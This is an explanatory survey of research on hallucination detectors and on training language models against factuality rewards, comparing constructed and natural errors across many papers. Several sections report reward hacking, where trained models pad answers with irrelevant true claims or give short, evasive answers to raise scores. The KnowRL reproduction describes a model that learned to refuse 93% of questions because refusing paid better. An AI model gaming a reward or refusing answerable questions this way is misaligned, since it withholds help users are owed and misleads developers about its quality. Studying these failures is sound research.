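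To train CriticGPT, OpenAI asked human trainers to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then describe them as if they had just discovered them. On naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. This is encouraging evidence that training on inserted bugs transfers to natural ones, though a preference between two critiques is a less strict test than counting the bugs each one found.

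### More convincing forgeries

Detectors learn little from obvious errors, so later work has tried to make the errors harder to spot. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained HaluCheck with DPO on 17,000 pairs, each with a true answer and a hallucinated one written to sound plausible. The false answers came from HaluEval and the medical benchmark MedHallu. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, estimated how well the source text seemed to support each false answer. The researchers dropped those with an estimate below 0.25 and trained on the rest from least to most convincing.

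The order made a large difference. The 3B model reached an F1 of 0.759 on MedHallu and 0.753 on HaluEval, compared with 0.694 and 0.631 when it saw the pairs in random order. Before training, the same Llama model had scored 0.499 and 0.726, and GPT-4o scored 0.737 on MedHallu. The smaller 1B model is less impressive than its F1 of 0.664 on MedHallu suggests. About half the answers in that test are hallucinated, so a detector that flagged everything would score

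2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.667

The 1B model's accuracy was 52.7%, which also suggests that it flagged nearly everything.

These test sets contain constructed errors of the same kind as the training data. On three question sets it had not trained on, the 3B model was right 57.3%, 62.5% and 57.7% of the time, which is 2.5 to 6.4 points higher than the untrained model. Half the answers in each set are hallucinated, so guessing would get 50%. The errors in these three sets are also deliberate alterations, so Pandit and colleagues have no result for natural errors.

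HDM-4B-RL relies on varied training errors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, had language models write tasks and answers based on 4,500 Wikipedia articles, then introduced errors in several ways. Their program might turn a red rose into a pink one, break one step in a chain of reasoning, or replace "3,900 people" with "nearly 4,000 people". It could also keep the answer and delete the supporting fact from the source. The same answer then appears with both labels, so the detector cannot rely on its wording and has to read the source.

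After four models checked the labels, 18,453 examples remained, about a third of which contained hallucinations. Qwen3-4B was then trained on these with GRPO, which was also used for Mix-GRM and HARPO. The model is rewarded for using a valid output format, giving the right verdict, and quoting the false sentences. As the formula is printed, quoting extra sentences does not lower the reward, whereas it would lower HARPO's.

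Liu and colleagues tested the detector on HaluEval, whose errors are constructed, and on RAGTruth and SummEval, which contain mistakes that models made while answering questions or summarising articles. The scores are macro-F1, the average of F1 for hallucinated answers and F1 for sound ones.

| Detector | HaluEval (constructed) | RAGTruth (natural) | SummEval (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 75.15 | 61.28 | 76.26 |
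| HDM-4B-RL | 83.96 | 68.52 | 75.88 |
| Lynx-8B | 86.96 | 60.25 | 68.39 |
| HHEM, 110 million parameters | 66.59 | 73.72 | 61.00 |
| o4-mini | 83.23 | 71.89 | 77.88 |

Training on forged errors raised scores by 8.8 points on HaluEval, which is a constructed test. On the two sets of natural errors, it raised the RAGTruth score by 7.2 points but lowered the SummEval score by 0.4. The table also shows that a constructed test can mislead anyone choosing a detector. Of the five detectors, Lynx-8B is the best on HaluEval and the worst on RAGTruth, while the tiny HHEM is the worst on HaluEval and the best on RAGTruth. The RAGTruth set has only about 160 hallucinated answers, so small gaps there mean little, but the 13-point gap between HHEM and Lynx is hard to attribute to chance.

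### Why constructed tests flatter a detector

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of error more directly. It gave reward models 475 factual questions, each with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Some of the inaccurate answers were natural, and others came from a model instructed to make subtle factual errors. The researchers tried different versions of the test, and reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural.

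The researchers don't report how large the difference was. It may also understate the problem, because they kept a question only if GPT-4o and Claude agreed on which answer was accurate, which removed around 30% of the data. This filter would tend to remove natural errors that fool strong judges.

One question in the benchmark is how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One wrong answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Another has both teams playing at least four innings each in a Test match, when each team bats at most twice. Malik and colleagues don't label which errors were deliberate, but a made-up rule with a silly name would presumably be easier to catch than a wrong number.

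Part of the gap comes from the mix of errors. Suppose that a detector catches a share r_t of the errors of type t. If type t makes up a share q_t of the constructed errors and p_t of the natural ones, then

recall on constructed errors = Σ q_t r_t

recall on natural errors = Σ p_t r_t

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of wrong numbers, 90% of invented names and 40% of subtle misreadings of a source. Its recall is 75% on a test with equal numbers of each. The same detector's recall falls to about 56% if the writer model's real errors are 10% wrong numbers, 20% invented names and 70% misreadings.

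A bigger worry is that detectors may miss types of error that nobody thought to write. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) at Amazon had language models write three kinds of bad reply to add to ordinary conversations: nonsensical ones, irrelevant ones, and ones that confused one entity with another. They then removed one kind from the training data and tested the detector on it. F1 for confused entities fell from 0.858 to 0.451 on one dataset, from 0.849 to 0.719 on another, and from 0.932 to 0.751 on a third. Detectors recognised nonsensical replies almost as well without training on them. But confusing one film or musician with another is much closer to what people usually mean by hallucination than nonsense is, and detectors needed examples to recognise it well.

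A detector can also pick up on style. If people or one model wrote the sound replies and another model wrote the false ones, length and tone may give away the label. Xie and colleagues therefore told the generator to imitate the style of the sound replies, but this raised F1 on style-matched errors by only around one point. Describing the kinds of error to write mattered more. Detectors trained on errors written without such descriptions scored at least 0.976 on other errors of that kind but only 0.839 to 0.878 on errors written with them, so a near-perfect score can simply mean that the test errors are easy to detect.

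Changing the model that writes the errors also lowered the scores. Average F1 was 0.938 on errors from the generator used in training and 0.846 on errors from other generators. Training on a mixture from several generators, with the total amount of data held constant, raised the score on other generators to 0.878 and made results more consistent. Three-quarters of the examples are hallucinated, so if the test sets have the same balance and F1 is computed for the hallucinated class, a detector that flagged everything would score 0.857, which is higher than the 0.846 from single-generator training.

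### Twenty real errors in 1,161 peer reviews

*HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest test of a detector trained only on constructed errors and then applied to real text. The researchers collected reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They then had Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences in these reviews to introduce errors, such as a wrong number or an exaggerated comparison, using a list of 205 specific error types. A hallucination here is a claim about the reviewed paper that the paper contradicts or doesn't support.

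The labels are imperfect. After each rewrite, a model checks that the sentence's meaning has changed, but not that the new sentence is false. A rewrite that is still true of the paper could therefore be labelled a hallucination.

For the real-world test, two experts read 1,161 unaltered NeurIPS reviews alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors in 20 reviews, or 1.7%. The table gives numbers of reviews, not sentences.

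| Detector | Reviews with errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on constructed errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on constructed errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

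Training on constructed errors helped both Qwen models find more of the real errors and raise fewer false alarms, which is good evidence that some of what they learned transfers to real errors. But the larger detector flagged 272 reviews to find 20 real errors, so an editor relying on it would check nearly 14 reviews for each one. False alarms were also common in a separate check, where Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 reviews and found that 11 of the 200 flags they inspected were real errors.

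Finding all 20 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the sample is so small. A detector that misses 10% of errors would still find all 20 about 12% of the time. A review also counts as found even if the detector flagged the wrong sentence. The detector flagged 22% of the clean reviews, so at that rate it would have flagged four or five of the 20 even if they had contained no errors.

The detector's poor precision on real reviews comes mostly from the rarity of real errors, which would lower the precision of a detector trained on any kind of data. On HalluPeer's constructed test, it caught 85% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged about 13% of the others, judging from its published accuracy and precision. At those rates, it would have found 17 errors in the real reviews and raised about 148 false alarms, for a precision of about 10%. The rest of the shortfall comes from the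 rise in the false-alarm rate, from 13% on the constructed test to 22% on the real reviews.

That rise probably comes more from the clean text than from the errors. Lin and colleagues built their benchmark from reviews that agreed with the final summary of each paper's reviews, which left out many odd or careless ones. Real reviews also quote exaggerated claims from the papers themselves, and the detector sometimes marked these as the reviewer's errors. A training set needs realistic clean text as well as realistic errors.

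Claude Opus 4.7, which had no special training for the task, made only three false alarms and missed three errors. For most uses it would be a much better detector than the trained one. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained detector to narrow the pool and having a person or stronger model make the final decision. This saves money when the stronger model is too expensive to run on everything, but it means the small detector's training matters less than its price.

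This test's 20 errors are in reviews written by people, who may not make the same mistakes as language models. A detector for model-written text still needs testing on natural errors from models.

HalluPeer also shows that a detector can do well on errors from an unfamiliar generator and still struggle with real text. When Mistral or Llama wrote the test errors instead of Qwen, the detector's F1 for whole reviews fell by at most two points, and with Llama it rose slightly. Mistral and Llama followed the same list of error types and the same instructions as Qwen, so switching generators changed the wording of the errors but not how they were designed.

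### What sampling changes

A search takes both sentences in a pair from the writer model. If that model produces "born in New York" and "born in Chicago" as sibling steps, the reward model can't use a difference in authorship to tell which is false. The errors are ones the writer model makes, in its own words. The correct sentences are also in its own words, which should help reduce false alarms. A reward model trained on sampled errors should therefore lose less accuracy when applied to natural text.

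However, search doesn't reproduce the natural mix of errors exactly. A program that keeps pairs with a large gap in step value will favour mistakes that make the final answer wrong. Rollouts would seldom mark a false aside that doesn't affect the answer, such as the remark about Frank Sinatra's birthplace, as the worse sentence. Sampled errors are still closer to the natural distribution than constructed ones, but their labels are noisier and sometimes systematically wrong. Constructed errors have cleaner labels because the program knows what it changed.

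Neither kind of data solves the problem that errors are rare in practice, because training pairs contain one worse text for every better one, whatever their source. Sampling does allow a developer to estimate how often the writer makes errors, as long as someone can check a random selection of its answers. The developer can then set the threshold for flags on text with a realistic share of errors, whereas a constructed dataset contains whatever share its designer chose.

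The advantage of sampling also shrinks when the writer model changes, because sampled errors are natural only for the model that produced them. In OpenAI's experience, ChatGPT's mistakes became more subtle as the model improved, so fewer of a new model's errors could be of the kinds an old detector was trained on. Rerunning the search on the new model would fix this but would require a new set of rollouts.

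Reward models can also favour particular writer models. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank eight writer models' answers to 977 prompts. Each group ranked text from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared reward models trained on the same preference data. So when a developer replaces the writer model, or uses one reward model to choose between several writers, scores can shift for reasons unrelated to truth.

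### Direct comparisons

At least two studies have compared training the same model on deliberately written errors and on natural ones. Training on deliberately written errors gave better results in both, but neither study settles the question.

Pandit and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models on either deliberately written hallucinations or ordinary failed answers, which were wrong answers a language model gave when asked the questions. On MedHallu, the 3B model's accuracy was 78.2% when trained on the written hallucinations and 71.7% when trained on the failed answers. Its F1 scores were 0.729 and 0.691, although the main results list the first as 0.759. One likely reason the written hallucinations worked better is that they were more convincing. MiniCheck gave those in the hardest group an average support score of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the failed answers.

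But MedHallu's test errors are also deliberately written, so only the model trained on written errors was tested on the kind of error it was trained on. The result shows that training a detector on convincing written errors helps it catch other convincing written errors.

Li and colleagues' comparison is closer to what is needed because it uses natural text. Llama3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and each reward model chose the one it rated best. The table gives the percentage of chosen solutions that had the right final answer, for reward models based on Llama-3-8B.

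| How the solution was chosen | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88 | 48 |
| Trained on human-labelled steps | 90 | 53 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 91 | 53 |
| Trained on constructed errors (FG-PRM) | 93 | 58 |

Each test set has only 100 problems, so FG-PRM's lead over Math-Shepherd's data is two problems on GSM8K and five on MATH. The standard error of the difference on MATH is about seven points. Li and colleagues averaged three rounds of sampling, which reduces some of the noise but doesn't make up for having so few problems.

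The comparison also favours the constructed data for reasons unrelated to how the errors arose. FG-PRM adds up the scores of six reward models, while the alternative uses one. Llama3-70B generated both the constructed errors and the solutions that the reward models had to judge. Math-Shepherd's data are older than Llama 3, so its sampled errors came from other models and lack the main advantage of sampling, which is that the training errors come from the same model as the text to be judged. The score is again the share of correct final answers, not the share of false steps found.

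A fair test would take equal numbers of sampled and constructed errors from the same writer model, train a separate copy of the same reward model on each set, and measure precision and recall on natural errors that people had marked. Repeating the test with a newer writer model would show which kind of training data stays more useful as writer models change.

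## What happens when a language model is trained against such a reward?

Training against a hallucination reward can sharply reduce false statements, but it can also teach a language model to write short, vague or off-topic text that scores well. Several papers report large gains, but in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model with each of five published methods and found that none clearly improved it overall.

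Training is a harder test of a reward than detection, because the writer model adapts to the reward's errors. A weakness that affects 1% of answers causes a detector to err in about 1% of cases, but training can make those answers common. The formula behind DPO shows how far this can go. If one kind of answer earns more than another by some gap, the best possible model under a penalty of strength β has

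new odds = old odds × e^(gap / β)

Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain padding, the padding adds 0.1 to the reward, and β is 0.01. The odds of a padded answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so more than 99% of answers end up padded. Real training usually stops well short of this limit, but it still makes padded answers more common.

Some of the rewards in these experiments come from a model trained to recognise hallucinations. Others come from a fixed program that prompts an ordinary language model to compare claims with documents. The language model being trained can learn to exploit the mistakes of either kind.

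### Rewarding steps as well as answers

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by rewarding correct final answers. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that this training makes models hallucinate more. They compared six pairs of models and found that the reasoning model in each pair hallucinated more. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave truthful answers to 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

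This comparison is weak evidence about the reward, because four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating R1's outputs, not by reinforcement learning. Li and Ng also report a counterexample outside the six pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored higher than GPT-4o on all three of their hallucination tests.

They also give a mathematical argument. If a model answers correctly with probability p and only correct answers earn a reward, most samples provide no signal when p is small. The noise in each update, relative to its average size, is then

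√( (1 − p) / p )

which is about 10 when p is 1%. The model also has to keep its output varied to find the rare correct answer, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer never gets a signal to change. This explains why training can be unstable or get stuck, but not why it must add false statements.

The proposed remedy, FSPO, scores each sentence of the reasoning with HHEM-2.1, a learned hallucination detector. A sentence gets 1 if the supplied Wikipedia evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The answer's reward is its correctness score, 1 or 0, plus the average of its sentence scores. FSPO also uses the sentence scores to adjust how training treats each sentence. If an answer did better than others in its group, GRPO would normally make every sentence in it more likely, but FSPO reverses the sign of the update for sentences that contradict the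 evidence, making them less likely. In a worse-than-average answer, FSPO reverses the sign for supported sentences, making them more likely.

Li and Ng used FSPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. The model's truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. On HaluEval-QA, where the model only had to pick the correct answer from two, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. FSPO also beat two versions of GRPO trained on the same data, one with answer rewards alone and one with sentence scores added to the total reward but no sign reversal. This suggests that applying each score to its own sentence helps.

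### Restarting from the first unfaithful sentence

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence against answer-only rewards. As GRPO trained one small model to answer questions about supplied articles, the model's final answers became more faithful to the articles, but its reasoning became less faithful. Even before training, on a set of questions about news stories called NewsQA, 67.4% of the model's answers were faithful, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unfaithful sentences.

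Their method, FaithRL, also uses HHEM-2.1 to check each sentence. At the first unfaithful sentence, it cuts the reasoning off, keeps the faithful opening and samples a new continuation. This gives two texts that share everything up to the error, much like sibling steps in a search tree. If the original earns reward R and the new version earns R′, the effect on the shared opening is the average, (R + R′)/2, and the effect on the two endings differs from that average by

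±(R′ − R)/2

When the rewards are −1 and +1, the opening gets 0, the unfaithful ending gets −1, and the new ending gets +1. Training therefore doesn't penalize the good sentences before the mistake.

FaithRL also rewards sentences individually. A sentence earns 1 if it is faithful and the final answer is right, and −1 otherwise. The model could exploit this in a new way, by padding its reasoning with correct sentences that added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore reduce a sentence's reward by 0.2 with each near-repetition, so the fifth repetition earns nothing. A separate penalty discourages repeated phrases.

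| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Faithful answers (%) | Match with reference answer (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.20 | 44.87 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 77.29 | 38.71 |
| FSPO | 69.50 | 54.17 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.19 | 54.31 |
| FaithRL | 79.77 | 62.28 |

The figures are averages over five sets of questions. With sentence scores alone and no resampling, FaithRL's answers were barely more faithful than the untrained model's, so the comparison between two continuations of the same text seems to have mattered most. Qwen3-1.7B was already good and benefited less, with its share of faithful answers rising only from 90.12% to 91.46%.

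The model's reasoning also improved. According to a different judge, Qwen3-32B, the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning behind correct NewsQA answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. This makes it less likely that the model had only learned to score well on HHEM. But every question came with a document that contained the evidence, so these results provide little evidence about facts that a model has to recall.

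### Precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which also supplied the length-matched pairs described earlier, rewards long answers written from memory. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a fixed checking program for this: VeriScore, which also scored those pairs, run here with a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. If the program finds support for S of T claims, the reward is

S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)

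The first term is the share of supported claims, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. On its own, it could favour a model that states one safe fact instead of fifty. The second term rewards detail, but a model could raise both terms by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article whatever the question. The third term is meant to prevent this by comparing the answer with one from the untrained model, using a prompted Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

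The researchers saw the irrelevance problem in their early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney, offered more information on immigration law, and then stated many correct facts about it.

A model can raise its reward by padding an answer with true but irrelevant claims. If the program finds support for 10 of an answer's 12 claims, the first term is 10/13 ≈ 0.77. Adding 10 such claims raises it to 20/23 ≈ 0.87, although the answer still contains the same two unsupported claims. The final version of the reward uses μ = 0.1, so an answer that loses the judge's preference because of the padding loses 0.1, almost exactly what it gained. An answer that the judge would have rejected anyway loses nothing.

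Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of the reward and tested the resulting models on six sets of questions. The last column shows how GPT-4o judged each answer against one from the model before this training.

| Reward | λ | μ | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
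| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The version with the highest share of supported claims had the lowest win rate. It had raised that share partly by adding general facts that didn't answer the question. The main model was trained on precision and relevance, without the detail term. Its answers still became more detailed, because the precision term, S/(1 + T), rises slightly with the number of claims even when the share supported stays the same.

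Offline DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was 37.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore beat DPO more on the quality of the answers than on their accuracy. VeriScore supplied both the reward and the test scores, though different models ran it in the test, and no people checked the results.

### Five methods on the same test

Amatya and colleagues reproduced this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others:

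- FLAME, which applies DPO to answers ranked by a claim checker.
- FactAlign, which uses a claim checker to label single answers and sentences as good or bad, and trains on those labels without pairing them.
- KnowRL, which uses reinforcement learning on short questions and gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, plus smaller rewards for format and for facts in the reasoning.
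- FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows an answer, adds the estimate to the prompt and trains with reinforcement learning.

FAITH uses a learned reward model. The factuality scores in the other four come from fixed checking programs.

The team first tried to repeat each paper's own experiment, and none of the five reproduced in full. FLAME again improved factuality, but by less than published. With a 70-billion-parameter model, its FActScore on biographies was 54.2, compared with 51.6 for ordinary training, a lead of 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not reproduce. A judge preferred its answers to those from ordinary training only 37.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% in the original paper. The original reward models were unavailable and the judge had changed, which may explain part of the gap.

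FactAlign's published model scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model on a measure that combines precision and detail. The team's own training run lowered the score by 2.6 points, but that run left out the general preference data that the original method mixes in. FAITH's reinforcement learning stage added 0.33 points of precision instead of 1.20, and the model never refused a question.

A reproduction of KnowRL matched its SimpleQA score, but accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71% only because the measure ignores refusals. The trained model refused 93.0% of the 500 questions, up from 10.2%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. An attempt with a chance p of being right earns an average reward of 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, while a refusal earns 1. Refusing therefore gives a higher average reward whenever p is below two-thirds, which covers nearly every SimpleQA question for a small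 model. Some of the reproduction team's own training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A run that followed the paper's settings, including an initial stage of supervised training, kept refusals near 0.2%.

For the common test, the team trained all five methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Method | SimpleQA correct (%) | TruthfulQA correct (%) | Supported claims per biography | Claims supported (%) | Supported and relevant (%) |
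|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 |
| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 |

FAITH's lead on biographies is meaningless, because its answers are only about three words long. The only other significant gain was FactGRPO's rise from 0.325 to 0.342 on a measure that combines precision and recall after removing irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when the team changed the number of claims that counts as a complete answer. No method improved significantly on another set of fact-seeking instructions.

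### What the reproduction can and can't rule out

The team trained FactGRPO for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. The run therefore shows that a tenth of the training isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the full method fails.

The reward doesn't penalize padding, but the short run doesn't show that training increased it. Amatya and colleagues found filler claims, which are true but irrelevant, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and they describe this as reward hacking. That was the lowest figure among the methods that write long answers; the highest was about 46%. The untrained model padded its biographies too. Removing irrelevant claims lowered its count of supported claims by 1.4 per biography, compared with 1.1 for FactGRPO. The fall in win rate in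 the original paper, where training ran to the end, is better evidence that training increased padding.

In individual cases, a bad answer can still receive a high reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of FactGRPO said that it might have no information about him, described what garden designers do, and named a few famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on the precision term. A request for the humorist Shaolin produced facts about the Shaolin Temple, which scored 0.84.

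The rewards did not cause the large drops on TruthfulQA either. After supervised training, FactGRPO scored 23.6% before reinforcement learning and 23.1% after it. FAITH scored 16.5% and then 17.0%. Across all the short questions, reinforcement learning changed each method's accuracy by at most 0.7 points. In these runs, the examples used for supervised training mattered far more than the choice of reward.

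Other shortcuts may have hurt particular methods. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but for the common test the team reused answers written by Llama-2 70B and by people. Earlier experiments with answers from other sources suggest that this could do harm. The team also ran each method only once, so the test doesn't show how much the results would vary between runs.

Changing how factuality was measured often made more difference than changing the method. When the team checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that write long answers. Replacing the judge for short answers changed up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels. In an audit of 300 claims, counting only those on which two human annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those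 it rejected. A reward built on it would therefore penalize many true statements. Similarly, people agreed with only 55% of the "irrelevant" labels, so the answers probably contain less filler than reported.

Together, the results are good evidence that published gains are fragile and that methods should be compared on a shared test, but much weaker evidence that any of these methods would fail if fully trained.

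### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) try to remove the incentive to pad by giving an answer a reward of 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker is a fixed, prompted Qwen3-32B that reads the whole answer at once.

Padding an answer can't raise this reward, because the answer gets 0 if the checker catches any false claim, however many true ones it contains. Extra claims only make failure more likely. If each claim has an independent 98% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, and one with 20 claims passes with probability 0.67. The obvious way for the model to cheat is therefore to say less. A fabricated detail about an obscure person may also pass, because the documents may contain nothing that contradicts it.

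The researchers compared this with a reward based on VeriScore's share of supported claims, apparently without a relevance term. They trained Qwen3-8B with each.

| Qwen3-8B | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| VeriScore reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

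The two rewards reduced false claims in long answers by similar amounts. The all-or-nothing reward was much better at preserving general answer quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, and at reducing wrong short answers.

The model's biographies became shorter, mostly by losing incorrect claims. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the model declined to answer 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess anyway, it did as well as it had before training, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

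This balance depends on the penalty for moving away from the original model. In one experiment with a penalty strength of 0.001, the model got high rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers. Raising the strength to 0.003 prevented this.

### A learned truthfulness reward

KLCF is the closest of these methods to training against a reward model built from search data. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, extracted their claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. They then trained a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true. The samples are whole answers instead of branches in a tree, but the errors occur naturally in the writer model's output and a program labels them.

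The supported claims also form a checklist for each question. KLCF rewards an answer for covering the checklist, for not contradicting it, and for a high average truthfulness score across all its claims. Because the fact-checking happens before training, scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore. This speed makes a learned reward attractive for reinforcement learning, which may require scoring many thousands of answers.

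The researchers varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. LongFact is another set of questions, and the win rate is the share of answers to it that a judge preferred to the original model's.

| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8 | 0.435 | 0.661 | – |
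| Checklist only | 48.8 | 0.424 | 0.678 | 95.0 |
| Learned truthfulness only | 69.6 | 0.724 | 0.369 | 36.8 |
| Both, equally weighted | 61.2 | 0.552 | 0.681 | 94.6 |

The learned reward made the model more accurate, and separate tests with retrieved evidence confirmed this. But the model's recall fell by almost half, and the judge usually preferred the original answers. On a harder set of questions, its win rate was only 15.3%. A model can raise a truthfulness score averaged over claims by leaving out anything uncertain, and the precision term in FactGRPO has the same weakness. The checklist counteracts this but lowers accuracy somewhat.

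The win rates are above 90% partly because the opponent was a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions and was working from ten examples. The checklist contains only facts that the original model produced in at least one of its samples, so KLCF can teach a model to state more reliably what it knows, but it isn't designed to add knowledge.

### Paying for what an answer should cover

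A checklist can also come from outside the writer model. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each list the points that a good answer should cover, and a third model merges the lists into a rubric. A prompted judge then checks the answer against the rubric and labels each sentence as supported or not, so the whole reward is a fixed program.

The coverage score C is 0.8 times the share of required points covered. An answer that covers all of them can earn up to 0.2 more for optional points. Covering six of eight required points, for example, gives 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6. The full reward is

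0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × R

where G is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise, and R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

| Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers (%) | Rubric coverage | Creative-writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4 | 0.459 | 20.8 |
| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 10.8 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 37.6 |
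| Support, rubric and relevance | 27.3 | 0.499 | 29.2 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less and the model became worse at creative writing, which it hadn't trained on. Rewarding the rubric score alone had the opposite effect. The combined reward improved on the untrained model in all three measures, and it also did so with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

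Support improved only modestly, however, and nearly three-quarters of the answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence. The weights help explain this, because a complete answer that the judge prefers but that contains a fabrication receives a reward of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers nothing on the rubric. In medicine or law, a developer would probably want to penalize fabrications more heavily. When the models had to write biographies without a source document, hardly any answers were fully supported under any of the rewards, as one would expect if the models lacked the facts.

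### Use by AI companies

Researchers at Meta, Baidu and Xiaomi worked on three of these rewards, but their papers describe experiments on open models, not the training of commercial products. There is some evidence that companies use similar methods in production. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had added GPT-4's corrected answers to its reward model's training data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that it had trained a judge model to find sentences unsupported by the given context, and had used it as a reward in training Kimi K2, a large model it released. Kimi K2's training combined many rewards, so the finished model's scores can't show how much this one reduced hallucination.
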